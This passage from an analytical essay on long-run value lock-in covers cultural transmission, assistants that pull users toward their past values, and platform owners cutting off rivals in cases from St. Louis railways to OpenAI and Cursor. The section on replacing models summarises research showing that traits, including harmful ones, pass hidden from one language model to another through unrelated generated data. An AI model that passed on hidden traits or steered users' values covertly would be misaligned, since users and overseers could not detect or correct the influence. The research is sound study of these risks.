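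In the Bisin and Verdier formula, if all parents pass on their trait with certainty, $d_A$ and $d_B$ are both 1, so $\Delta q$ is zero. Whatever mix of values existed when the technology arrived would then persist, as long as all groups had children at the same rate and people kept the values they started with. This wouldn't require anyone to block change, because each family would choose children who agreed with it, and those children would probably do the same.

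If only one group used the technology, the mix of values would change quickly. Suppose 5% of parents pass on their values with certainty, and all other parents do so with a probability of 20%. That group would grow from 5% to a majority after five generations, or about 150 years. This would pressure other parents to use the technology too, even if they would rather let their children make up their own minds.

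Both examples assume that designed preferences survive a lifetime of experience. MacAskill thinks people might also learn to make their own beliefs permanent, so that a religious believer, for example, could choose never to doubt again. Some might do this to prove their loyalty to a group. If that became common, the society's values would change little, whether through generational turnover or through people changing their minds.

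### Assistants that remember who their users were

AI could also make people with ordinary lifespans revise their views more slowly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in July 2026, models this possibility. In the model, everyone has a personal assistant that learns its user's values from past behaviour. The assistant's picture of the user is always slightly out of date, and the assistant pulls the user towards that picture.

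In the simplest version, $V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ for the values that would best suit current conditions. They change according to

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = a(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = l(V-M),$$

where $a$ is the assistant's influence, $l$ its learning rate and $w$ the user's own learning rate. Suppose conditions change at a steady speed $v$. After a while, the user and the assistant change at the same speed, but both trail behind. The assistant's picture must be $v/l$ behind the user, because only then does it learn at speed $v$. It therefore pulls the user back by $av/l$ per step. To keep up in spite of this, the user has to be far enough behind current conditions that $w$ times the gap equals $v + av/l$, so

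$$\text{gap} = \frac{a+l}{lw}\,v.$$

By default, $a$ and $l$ are 0.1 and $w$ is 0.05, so the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be 20 steps behind. A step has no defined length in the model. Under steady change, the lag stays constant, so people with assistants adopt new values as fast as people without them, only 20 steps later.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, very large change in conditions. A population with weak assistant influence ($a = 0.1$) recovered quickly. One with strong influence ($a = 0.5$), which they describe as trapped, was still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps after the shock. But they prove that in their basic model the effects of any shock eventually die away. The following figures come from solving the two equations above with the default learning rates.

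| Assistant's influence ($a$) | Lag under steady change | Share of a shock left after 120 steps | Steps until 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 0.2% | 46 |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 6% | 98 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 37% | 287 |

The strongly influenced population probably looked trapped because the run ended before it could recover. But if large shocks came more often than every few hundred steps, it might never recover.

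Three extensions of the model come closer to lock-in. In one, institutions adjust to what people already value, so when users change slowly, the conditions they are trying to follow change more slowly too. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, society changes at half its outside speed without assistants, a third with assistants at the default influence, and a seventh when $a$ is 0.5. In another, people learn about the world partly through their assistants. The default lag of 40 steps grows to 90 if the assistant supplies half of what they learn and to 490 if it supplies nine-tenths. People would stop learning about new conditions entirely only if the assistant supplied everything.

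The third extension gives assistants some fixed values chosen by the developer. If these values influence the assistant as strongly as the user does, then with the default settings people move only half as far as conditions do. This effect is permanent in the model, but a real developer could revise the values.

The model's main assumption, that assistants pull people towards their own past values, is untested. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions, including one in which short conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. These experiments show that AI can influence people, but an assistant could just as well introduce its users to new ideas. The model also keeps the pull equally strong when people use their assistants less, so it probably overstates the influence of an assistant that people have stopped trusting.

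The model also assumes that adapting to current conditions is good. If a society were abandoning human rights, assistants that slowed its citizens' adaptation might protect those rights. The most important limitation for a thousand-year question is that nobody in the simulations is born or dies. A young person would start with a new assistant that had no old picture to preserve, unless parents or developers supplied one. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their results apply only within a generation.

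Developers could also shorten the lag fairly easily. If an assistant fully updated its picture of the user at every step, the default lag would fall from 40 steps to 22.

### When AI models replace each other

Developers often replace an AI model within months, so a thousand years could contain a couple of thousand generations of models. If each generation started afresh, values would be unlikely to persist in AI systems.

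But developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, and this can pass on the older models' traits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that this can happen even when the text seems unrelated to the trait. The researchers instructed a language model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with obvious negative associations.

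This hidden inheritance generally worked only when both models had started from the same underlying model, so it may stop when a developer trains a new one from scratch. The experiments also trained models on large amounts of text from a single source, whereas developers usually mix many sources. Cloud and co-authors therefore showed that hidden inheritance is possible, but not how much happens between commercial models or whether it would continue over many versions.

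This limit doesn't apply to traits that are visible in the text. If an AI model always gives cautious medical advice, any model that learns from its answers can pick up the same caution. Tomašev and colleagues model a version of this in which assistants learn from each other as well as from their users. Suppose two users who never meet have opposite values, at +1 and −1, and their assistants learn from each other ten times as strongly as from the users. The assistants' estimates of their users' values then settle at about +0.05 and −0.05. Each assistant's estimate is much closer to the other assistant's than to its own user's values, and the assistant pulls that user towards the middle.

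Even so, a trait fades if each model version inherits it imperfectly. If each version inherits 90% of the previous version's trait and a new version appears every six months, half of the trait is gone in a little over three years. For half to remain after a thousand years, developers would probably have to test each new model against the old one and correct the differences.

A developer could avoid the influence of earlier models by training a new one only on text that people wrote before AI models were common. But that text gets older every year, and the new model would inherit its writers' values.

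## How have platform owners used dependence to exclude rivals?

Innovation, foreign competition and new generations can end a soft lock-in only if people can still reach the alternatives. A company that owns something others depend on can sometimes block that access, which is how a soft lock-in becomes harder to escape in practice. The evidence is unusually good because courts have forced several of these companies to hand over their contracts and emails.

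In the usual sequence, the owner of a platform (a product or service that other firms build on or use to reach customers) first lets almost anyone use it. This attracts customers and firms with complementary products, and those firms come to depend on the platform. Then one of them starts competing with the owner, or a competitor buys it, and the owner withdraws access or changes the terms. For example, the supplier of the town hall's AI assistant might welcome independent planning tools that run inside it, then cut off a toolmaker that launched its own assistant.

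### Why open a platform and then close it?

Foreclosure means keeping rivals from competing by controlling something they need. Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued in the mid-twentieth century that it often isn't profitable. Suppose a town hall would pay 100 for the assistant with the supplier's own planning tool, and 110 for the assistant with a better tool that several independent firms make. Either tool costs 5 to provide. If the supplier shuts out the independent firms, it charges 100 and keeps 95 after paying for its own tool. If it lets them in, competition keeps the price of their tool at 5, and the supplier can charge 105 for the assistant alone, which earns it 10 more than shutting them out.

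This argument fails if a complementary product could grow into a replacement for the platform. If letting the toolmakers in gives them a 20% chance of taking all of the town hall's business, the supplier's expected profit falls from 105 to 84, so it earns more by shutting them out. In this example, exclusion is more profitable once the chance exceeds about 10%. The argument also fails if the owner can't raise the platform's price. WhatsApp is free to consumers, so its owner, Meta, can't easily charge them more when other firms' products make it more useful.

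An owner can also profit without shutting anyone out. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rival can serve a customer for 6 and the owner for 8, so the rival wins by charging slightly less than 8. If the owner makes the rival pay 3 for access, the rival's cost rises to 9. The owner can then win the customer by charging just under 9, which is more than the customer paid before. The owner never has to sell at a loss, unlike a firm that tries to ruin its competitors with low prices.

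Owners often have good reasons to be open while a platform is growing. Suppose 100 million people might join, and $n$ million already have. A partner's product attracts 5% of the remaining people each year, and each is worth 10 to the owner. But the partner also takes business worth 1 per existing user that the owner could have had. Openness pays as long as

$$0.05 \times 10 \times (100 - n) > n,$$

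which is true until the platform has about 33 million users. At 10 million, the owner gains 45 million from the partner and loses 10 million. At 90 million, it gains 5 million and loses 90 million. The owner may never have planned to close the platform, because its incentives change as the platform fills up.

Partners can foresee that a platform owner might cut them off, and some negotiate long notice periods or keep a second supplier. An owner that cuts off one partner may also frighten the others. But a small firm may have only one way to reach its customers, and a few years of rapid growth can be worth the risk.

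### The St. Louis railway terminal

The oldest well-known case concerned the power to exclude more than actual exclusion. In 1889, the financier Jay Gould and several railway companies formed the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis. It came to control both railway bridges across the Mississippi there and the ferry company that carried railway wagons. By the time the government sued, 14 companies owned the association, but about 24 lines met in the city. Hills and the river left little room to build another route.

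A new company could join only if every existing owner agreed. The owners let other railways use the tracks for the same charges they paid themselves, but their agreement didn't entitle outsiders to this.

In 1912, the Supreme Court ruled that the arrangement was illegal. The Court largely accepted the owners' argument that one shared terminal was more efficient than several competing ones, so it didn't order a break-up but required the association to admit any railway on reasonable terms and serve non-members on equal terms. If the owners failed to reorganise it in this way, the government could have it dissolved. Railways still depended on the terminal, but its owners could no longer exclude rivals, so the lock-in became soft again. Several of North America's largest railways still own the association today.

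### Microsoft and Netscape

In the 1990s, Microsoft used its control of Windows against Netscape's web browser, Navigator, which ran on Windows and other operating systems. Most personal computers used Windows, largely because most software was written for it. If developers wrote programs to run inside the browser, customers would have less reason to buy Windows.

Microsoft normally gave developers the technical information they needed to make programs work with Windows. In 1995, it withheld some of what Netscape needed until October, two months after Windows 95 went on sale, and Netscape missed most of the Christmas season. Microsoft then barred computer makers from removing its own browser, Internet Explorer. It made deals with internet providers such as AOL to promote Internet Explorer almost exclusively, and it threatened to stop making Office for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet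 Explorer the default. Netscape's share of browser use fell from about 80% in early 1996 to about half by mid-1998.

In June 2001, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. But the judges regarded improving Internet Explorer and giving it away as legitimate competition, and they let Microsoft forbid computer makers to replace the Windows desktop entirely. They also didn't require proof that Netscape would have ended the monopoly, because they thought it was enough that Microsoft had suppressed a plausible threat. The ruling is therefore strong evidence that Microsoft excluded a rival, but weaker evidence that Windows would otherwise have lost its position.

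The appeals court also overturned an order to split Microsoft in two. Under a settlement that began later that year, Microsoft had to share technical information and let computer makers promote other browsers. This came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. But Netscape had published its browser's code in 1998, and other developers turned it into Firefox, which appeared in 2004. Internet Explorer, once used by more than 90% of people online, lost first place to Google's Chrome around 2012. Chrome now has roughly two-thirds of browser use, so one browser still dominates even though Microsoft has lost its lead.

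### Vine and the ruling for Meta

In January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for sharing six-second videos. New users could find their friends on it by connecting their Facebook accounts, as they could on many other apps. On launch day, a Facebook executive proposed in an email to shut off this access, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied "Yup, go for it." A committee of the British Parliament published the exchange in 2018.

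Facebook said publicly that it restricted a small number of apps that copied its functions or used its data to grow without giving its users much in return. The complaint is fair, since Facebook had built the network of friends and Vine's owner was a direct competitor, but the timing and the emails suggest that Facebook was mainly concerned about the competition.

The cut-off probably didn't decide what happened to Vine. The app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within three months, and users could still find friends through Twitter or their phone contacts. Vine lost ground after Facebook-owned Instagram added video that June, and Twitter announced in 2016 that it would close the app. In 2018, Facebook abandoned its policy against apps that copied its main functions.

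No court has found that Facebook's treatment of Vine was illegal. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, cited it in a 2020 lawsuit against Facebook. Judge James Boasberg ruled in 2021 that a company can generally refuse to deal with its competitors. He accepted that withdrawing access from existing partners might sometimes be illegal, but thought events in 2013 were too old to justify an injunction.

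The rest of the lawsuit concerned Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta, in November 2025. The regulator had to show that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and Boasberg found that Meta didn't have one, because TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users. Looking at posts from friends made up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. The regulator appealed in January 2026.

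This ruling is good evidence that dependence on a platform doesn't always protect its owner. Vine wanted Facebook's lists of friends, but TikTok didn't need them because it mostly showed people videos from strangers. A rival can sometimes make a platform less important by finding a product that works without it. However, Boasberg was deciding whether Meta still had a monopoly, so his ruling doesn't show that the earlier purchases were harmless. TikTok's Chinese parent company also had far more money for advertising than most entrants do.

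### Google's payments for default search

Google instead restricted its rivals by paying the owners of other platforms. From 2005, it shared advertising revenue with Apple in return for being the default search engine in Apple's browser, Safari. Google later made similar deals with other browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks. In 2021, it paid $26.3 billion for these default placements, and about half of all American searches went through them.

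The lock-in was soft for users, who could change their search engine in under a minute. But defaults strongly affect what people use. Microsoft's Bing, the default search engine in its Edge browser, handled about 80% of searches on Edge, compared with about 6% of all American searches. Part of this difference may arise because people who dislike Google choose Edge. In an experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, about a third of Google users who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards. This suggests that many people stay with Google because they have never seriously tried the alternative.

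In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He accepted that Google had the best search engine and that browser companies had often chosen it for that reason. But Google's contracts with these companies kept rivals small. Search engines use clicks to identify useful results, so a rival with fewer searches is harder to improve, which gives browser companies another reason to choose Google.

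The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. In September 2025, he declined, but barred exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He still let Google pay to be the default search engine, partly because browser companies such as Mozilla rely on the money, and later limited these deals to one year at a time. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

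Mehta was cautious mainly because of generative AI. He thought AI companies were already better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. It is still unclear whether AI or the court's remedies will do more to weaken Google's dominance, because the remedies and the new competitors arrived at about the same time.

### Windsurf and Cursor

AI companies have recently faced similar decisions about customers that become rivals. Windsurf was a program for writing software with AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive said that Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Users could still use Claude in Windsurf by connecting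 their own Anthropic accounts.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Both reasons are plausible. Serving Windsurf's customers did use hardware that other customers wanted. But OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and a smaller company, Cognition, bought it instead. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access, about six weeks after cutting it off. The quick reversal suggests that Anthropic cut Windsurf off more because OpenAI was expected to own it than because computing power was short.

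A similar dispute in 2026 involved Cursor, another AI program for writing software, which had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed ending supply on 12 November 2026, the longest notice the contract provided for, and said it would not supply any future models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed owners.

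OpenAI said it couldn't rely on SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms. Musk had admitted in court that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service, and OpenAI said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. OpenAI was also about to release Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and wanted more control over how customers used it. These reasons are serious, because a competitor with large-scale access to a model can train its own on the model's answers, but they don't rule out a competitive motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI was starting to use access to its models to compete, and was strengthening Codex, its own coding tool.

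Cursor was much less dependent on OpenAI than Netscape had been on Windows. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that developers could still use those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or cloud services such as Microsoft's.

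The planned cut-off never happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. The earlier models had stayed available throughout, so the exclusion was limited to about three months without new ones.

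OpenAI said that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible, and that it included stronger protections for its models and their outputs. If so, the security concern was real and the companies found a way to address it without cutting off access. But the threat of a cut-off may also have helped OpenAI get better terms. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), neither company disclosed the financial terms, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far money influenced the agreement.

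### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta's restrictions on WhatsApp follow the full sequence more closely than any other AI case. In 2018, Meta launched an interface that let businesses message customers on WhatsApp, and AI companies later used it to offer their assistants there. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* reports that Meta had encouraged conversational AI on the service and gave some of the companies technical help. Users could message ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or several smaller assistants the same way they would message a friend.

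Meta also put its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025, it banned other companies from using WhatsApp's business interface if their main product was an AI assistant. The ban applied immediately to new companies and from 15 January 2026 to those already using the interface. A shop could still use another company's AI model to answer questions about its deliveries. The ban therefore mainly affected products that competed with Meta AI.

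The Italian competition authority acted first. It had opened a case in July 2025 over how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy while the case continued. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers but then began charging for each of the assistants' messages.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026, Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission thought would exclude them about as effectively as the ban had. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee unsustainable for competitors. A small fee per message can exclude rivals because conversations with an assistant contain so many messages. Suppose the fee were 5 cents, and a customer paying a rival $20 a month received 20 replies a day. The fees would come to about $30 a month, so the rival would lose money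 on that customer before paying for anything else.

On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp. Its announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), describes the order as a way to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition during the investigation. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Turkey's competition authority has also ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants on workable terms.

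Meta mainly argued that AI assistants strained systems designed for other uses, and that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid business service for free. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The complaint about cost seems reasonable, since WhatsApp has to carry the messages, but a fee that only covered that cost would have answered it. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain and its claim that rivals didn't need WhatsApp.

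The last claim is harder to dismiss, because people can use ChatGPT through its own app or website. The Commission's view depends partly on convenience and habit. A company whose assistant is already in a messaging app people open every day has a large advantage over one that must persuade them to install something else. Exclusion would probably hurt small developers more than OpenAI, which already has an enormous audience.

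Meta's earlier openness also weakened its legal position. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that when a dominant company refuses access it has never granted, European law usually treats the refusal as an abuse only if competitors can't do without that access. Abuse is easier to establish when the company withdraws access it had already granted. This protects firms that have come to depend on a platform, but it could also discourage owners from opening one.

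t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reports that ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in July 2026, about half a year after Meta excluded it. The Microsoft case took much longer, and Netscape had lost its independence before the courts finished. A similar dispute about Google's Android is moving more slowly than the WhatsApp one. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the Commission told Google in July 2026 to open features such as voice activation to rival assistants, and Google has appealed.

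### How long did the exclusions last?

The table compares the seven main cases. It shows how long each owner kept the terms that excluded rivals, or the power to exclude them, which can differ greatly from how long the owner was dominant.

| Case | How long the exclusion lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis terminal | about 23 years (1889–1912) | Supreme Court ruling |
| Microsoft and Netscape | about 6 years (1995–2001) | appeal ruling and settlement |
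| Facebook and Vine | about 4 years (2013–2017) | nothing before Vine closed |
| Google's exclusive defaults | about 20 years (2005–2025) | court order, now under appeal |
| Anthropic and Windsurf | about 6 weeks (2025) | sale to a different buyer |
| Meta and rival assistants in Europe | about 6 months (2026) | temporary order by the European Commission |
| OpenAI and Cursor (new models only) | about 3 months (2026) | new agreement |

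Courts or regulators ended four of the seven exclusions, including all three older ones that ended before the excluded product closed. New technology did more than courts or regulators to weaken the owners' dominance. Firefox and Chrome ended Internet Explorer's lead several years after the ruling against Microsoft, and TikTok weakened Facebook's position without help from a court. People may not switch to an alternative even after an exclusion ends. Google still handles roughly nine in ten searches, and most desktop computers still run Windows.

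The exclusions in the table lasted a total of about 54 years, and six of them ended before the excluded product closed. That is a hazard rate of roughly 11% a year, or a half-life of about six years. At that rate, an exclusion would have practically no chance of lasting a century, let alone a thousand years.

The main reason not to trust this extrapolation is that all the owners were subject to governments that could overrule them. Courts and regulators brought about four of the six endings, and without those the hazard would fall to under 4% a year. The other two endings involved AI companies that had kept a customer out for a few weeks or months. In the older cases, no owner voluntarily gave up an exclusion while the excluded product was still on the market. We can't tell from those cases how long an exclusion would last if the owner controlled the courts, or if everyone depended on the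 owner too much to punish it.

The sample is also very selective. We know about these cases mostly because a large company complained or a government sued. If a platform owner quietly discouraged a start-up from launching, there may be no record of it. An exclusion that nobody challenged could have lasted much longer than those in the table. But many minor restrictions probably end within weeks without attracting attention.

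Finally, these markets are too new for any platform owner to have shown that it can exclude rivals for centuries. Web browsers have existed for less than 40 years, and people have used AI assistants like ChatGPT for about four.

Platform owners have deliberately restricted access when a partner threatened their position, though they often had other reasons as well. They have also acted quickly. Facebook cut off Vine on the day Vine launched, and Windsurf had less than a week's notice before losing access. The owners needed neither a new law nor force because they already controlled the connection. Before SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI had secured the right to cancel Cursor's contract, so it had the power to exclude Cursor while the two companies still appeared to be cooperating normally.

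## Could dependence on AI be used to block alternatives?

The power to cut off a customer gives a supplier little control if the customer can easily go elsewhere. Cursor could have refused most demands from OpenAI, because it relied little on OpenAI's models. But a town hall that relied on one AI assistant for everything might have to agree if the supplier told it to stop using a rival's planning tool.

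### When does dependence give leverage?

A supplier has leverage if it can withdraw the service, the user's alternatives are poor, and the supplier would lose less than the user from the withdrawal. Suppose the assistant is worth 100 a year to the town hall after its fees, and the best alternative is worth 70. The town hall would rather meet demands that cost it up to 30 than lose the assistant. The supplier's threat to leave is believable if it earns 5 a year from the contract, but if it earns 50, the town hall might reasonably refuse its demands and expect it to stay.

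In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains this kind of power over its trading partners because it can interrupt the trade, especially if they would struggle to find other markets. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Ending that trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but not in Germany.

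Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many international networks send most of their traffic through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can monitor the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut its opponents out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. Banks had joined SWIFT mainly because other banks used it, and this network effect produced a soft lock-in. In 2012, governments used that lock-in to exclude many Iranian banks, when European sanctions forced SWIFT to disconnect them.

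### Rare earths and the search for substitutes

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in car motors and weapons. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week in May. The controls cost China little, because rare earths are a tiny part of its exports. That autumn the two countries agreed a truce, in which China suspended a wider set of controls for a year and the United States lowered some tariffs.

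China's leverage worked, but it also gave its customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025, the American defence department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese supplies couldn't drive it out of business. Japan had started looking for other suppliers earlier, after Chinese shipments stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010. It financed an Australian producer, Lynas, but Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell only from about 90% to about 60% over more than a decade.

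The same reasoning applies to the town hall. Suppose a backup system would cost 4 a year and raise the town hall's outside option from 70 to 90. The backup saves 20 in any year when the supplier withdraws, so it is worth buying if the chance of withdrawal is above 20%. The town hall might put that chance at 1% before any threat and at 50% after one, so a threat would make the backup worth buying. Using leverage therefore tends to weaken it, and an owner that wants to keep it for decades should use it rarely. This protection fails if users can no longer afford to build an alternative.

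### Does relying on AI make people worse at working without it?

If the town hall's staff forget how to draft a budget, its outside option might fall from 70 to 40. The supplier could then demand twice as much without improving the assistant.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the doctors had AI on some days and not on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4%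 of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of about a fifth is large, but AI may not have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, though more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points to workload, since the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with doctors finding as many advanced adenomas as before. This objection seems weaker to me, because advanced adenomas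 are often larger and presumably easier to see.

A later Norwegian trial found no significant loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

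| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, users could recover fairly quickly from being cut off, which would give the supplier less leverage. However, some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

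Randomised experiments show that using AI for a task can make people worse at it immediately after the AI is removed. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments, with a final sample of 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, but they chose to use it that way and may have differed from the rest. The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it had probably excluded more weak participants from the group without AI.

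These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish lasting skill loss. None of this research covers people who never learn the skill, which is the case that matters most over centuries. Today's budget officers could relearn what they once knew, but their successors might have nobody to teach them.

### Could people relearn a lost skill?

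Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible. In their model, people's skill $H$ and the share of tasks they delegate $D$ both run from 0 to 1, and skill changes according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD.$$

People learn at rate $\alpha$ from the tasks they still do, and forget at rate $\beta$ as they delegate. Learning builds on existing skill, so people with none learn very slowly. The small constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets them start learning. Delegation keeps growing as long as the AI is better than they are.

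Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from zero skill takes about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which is 500 years if $\alpha$ is 0.2 a year and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. But this assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start. Learning speeds up as skill returns, and with no delegation, their equation gives only about 23 years to regain half of full skill. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating to a better AI, and much less because they couldn't relearn, so the lock-in is soft. Still, 23 years is plenty of time for a supplier to use its leverage.

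The model also predicts that people would keep much more of their skill if they had to do 20% of tasks without AI. It is plausible that this would help preserve skill, but the size of the effect is uncertain because Park and colleagues estimated some of their forgetting rates from single results, including the disputed Polish one.

### Errors that nobody catches

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, people can have a growing reason to delegate work to AI as others do, even after undetected errors and lost skills start to make that work worse. The paper treats checking the work as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if nobody did. For example, suppose two offices share documents, and each gets a payoff of 4 if both check what the AI produces. If only one checks, it gets 1, while the other gets 5 because it saves time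 and still benefits from the first office's care. If neither checks, each gets 2. Each office does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 4.

The paper calls the result delegation lock-in, but notes that it can become unstable if errors multiply. A leader in Arthur's model never faces this danger, because its advantage only grows. The paper's formula covers only the payoff from delegating, but skill loss also makes unaided work worse. Suppose delegated work is worth 10 to an office and unaided work is worth 6. If errors reduce the value of delegated work to 7 and lost skills reduce the value of unaided work to 3, the office is worse off but has as much reason to delegate as before. Errors would end the lock-in only if delegated work deteriorated faster than people's own abilities.

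The paper has no data on which would deteriorate faster. It describes two ways to avoid delegation lock-in. Institutions could require people to check AI's work, or a minority who care about accuracy could keep checking it anyway. That minority would also preserve skills that other people might need if a supplier cut them off.

### Owners and governments

An AI company could turn dependence into hard lock-in by attaching conditions to access, much as Meta did with WhatsApp's business interface. Carvalho warns that leading AI companies could harm disfavoured firms, or even whole countries, by denying them critical applications. The damage could be much greater than in a single market, because AI might do much of the thinking in every industry.

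For now, open-weight models limit this threat. If a free open-weight model raised the town hall's outside option from 70 to 90, the supplier could demand only 10. But the town hall would need hardware and staff to run the model, or another company to run it.

Governments could use the same leverage through companies under their authority. According to the Associated Press, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to open-source office software, so here, as with rare earths, the user sought a substitute after one apparent cut-off.

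A government may make threats that a company wouldn't. A company that earns 50 a year from a foreign customer has good reason to keep serving that customer, but a government that orders it to stop doesn't lose the 50. Governments could also benefit from the panopticon effect. For example, an AI assistant that drafts a foreign ministry's budget might reveal that the ministry plans to pay for a replacement, and the supplier's government could then apply pressure before the replacement was ready.

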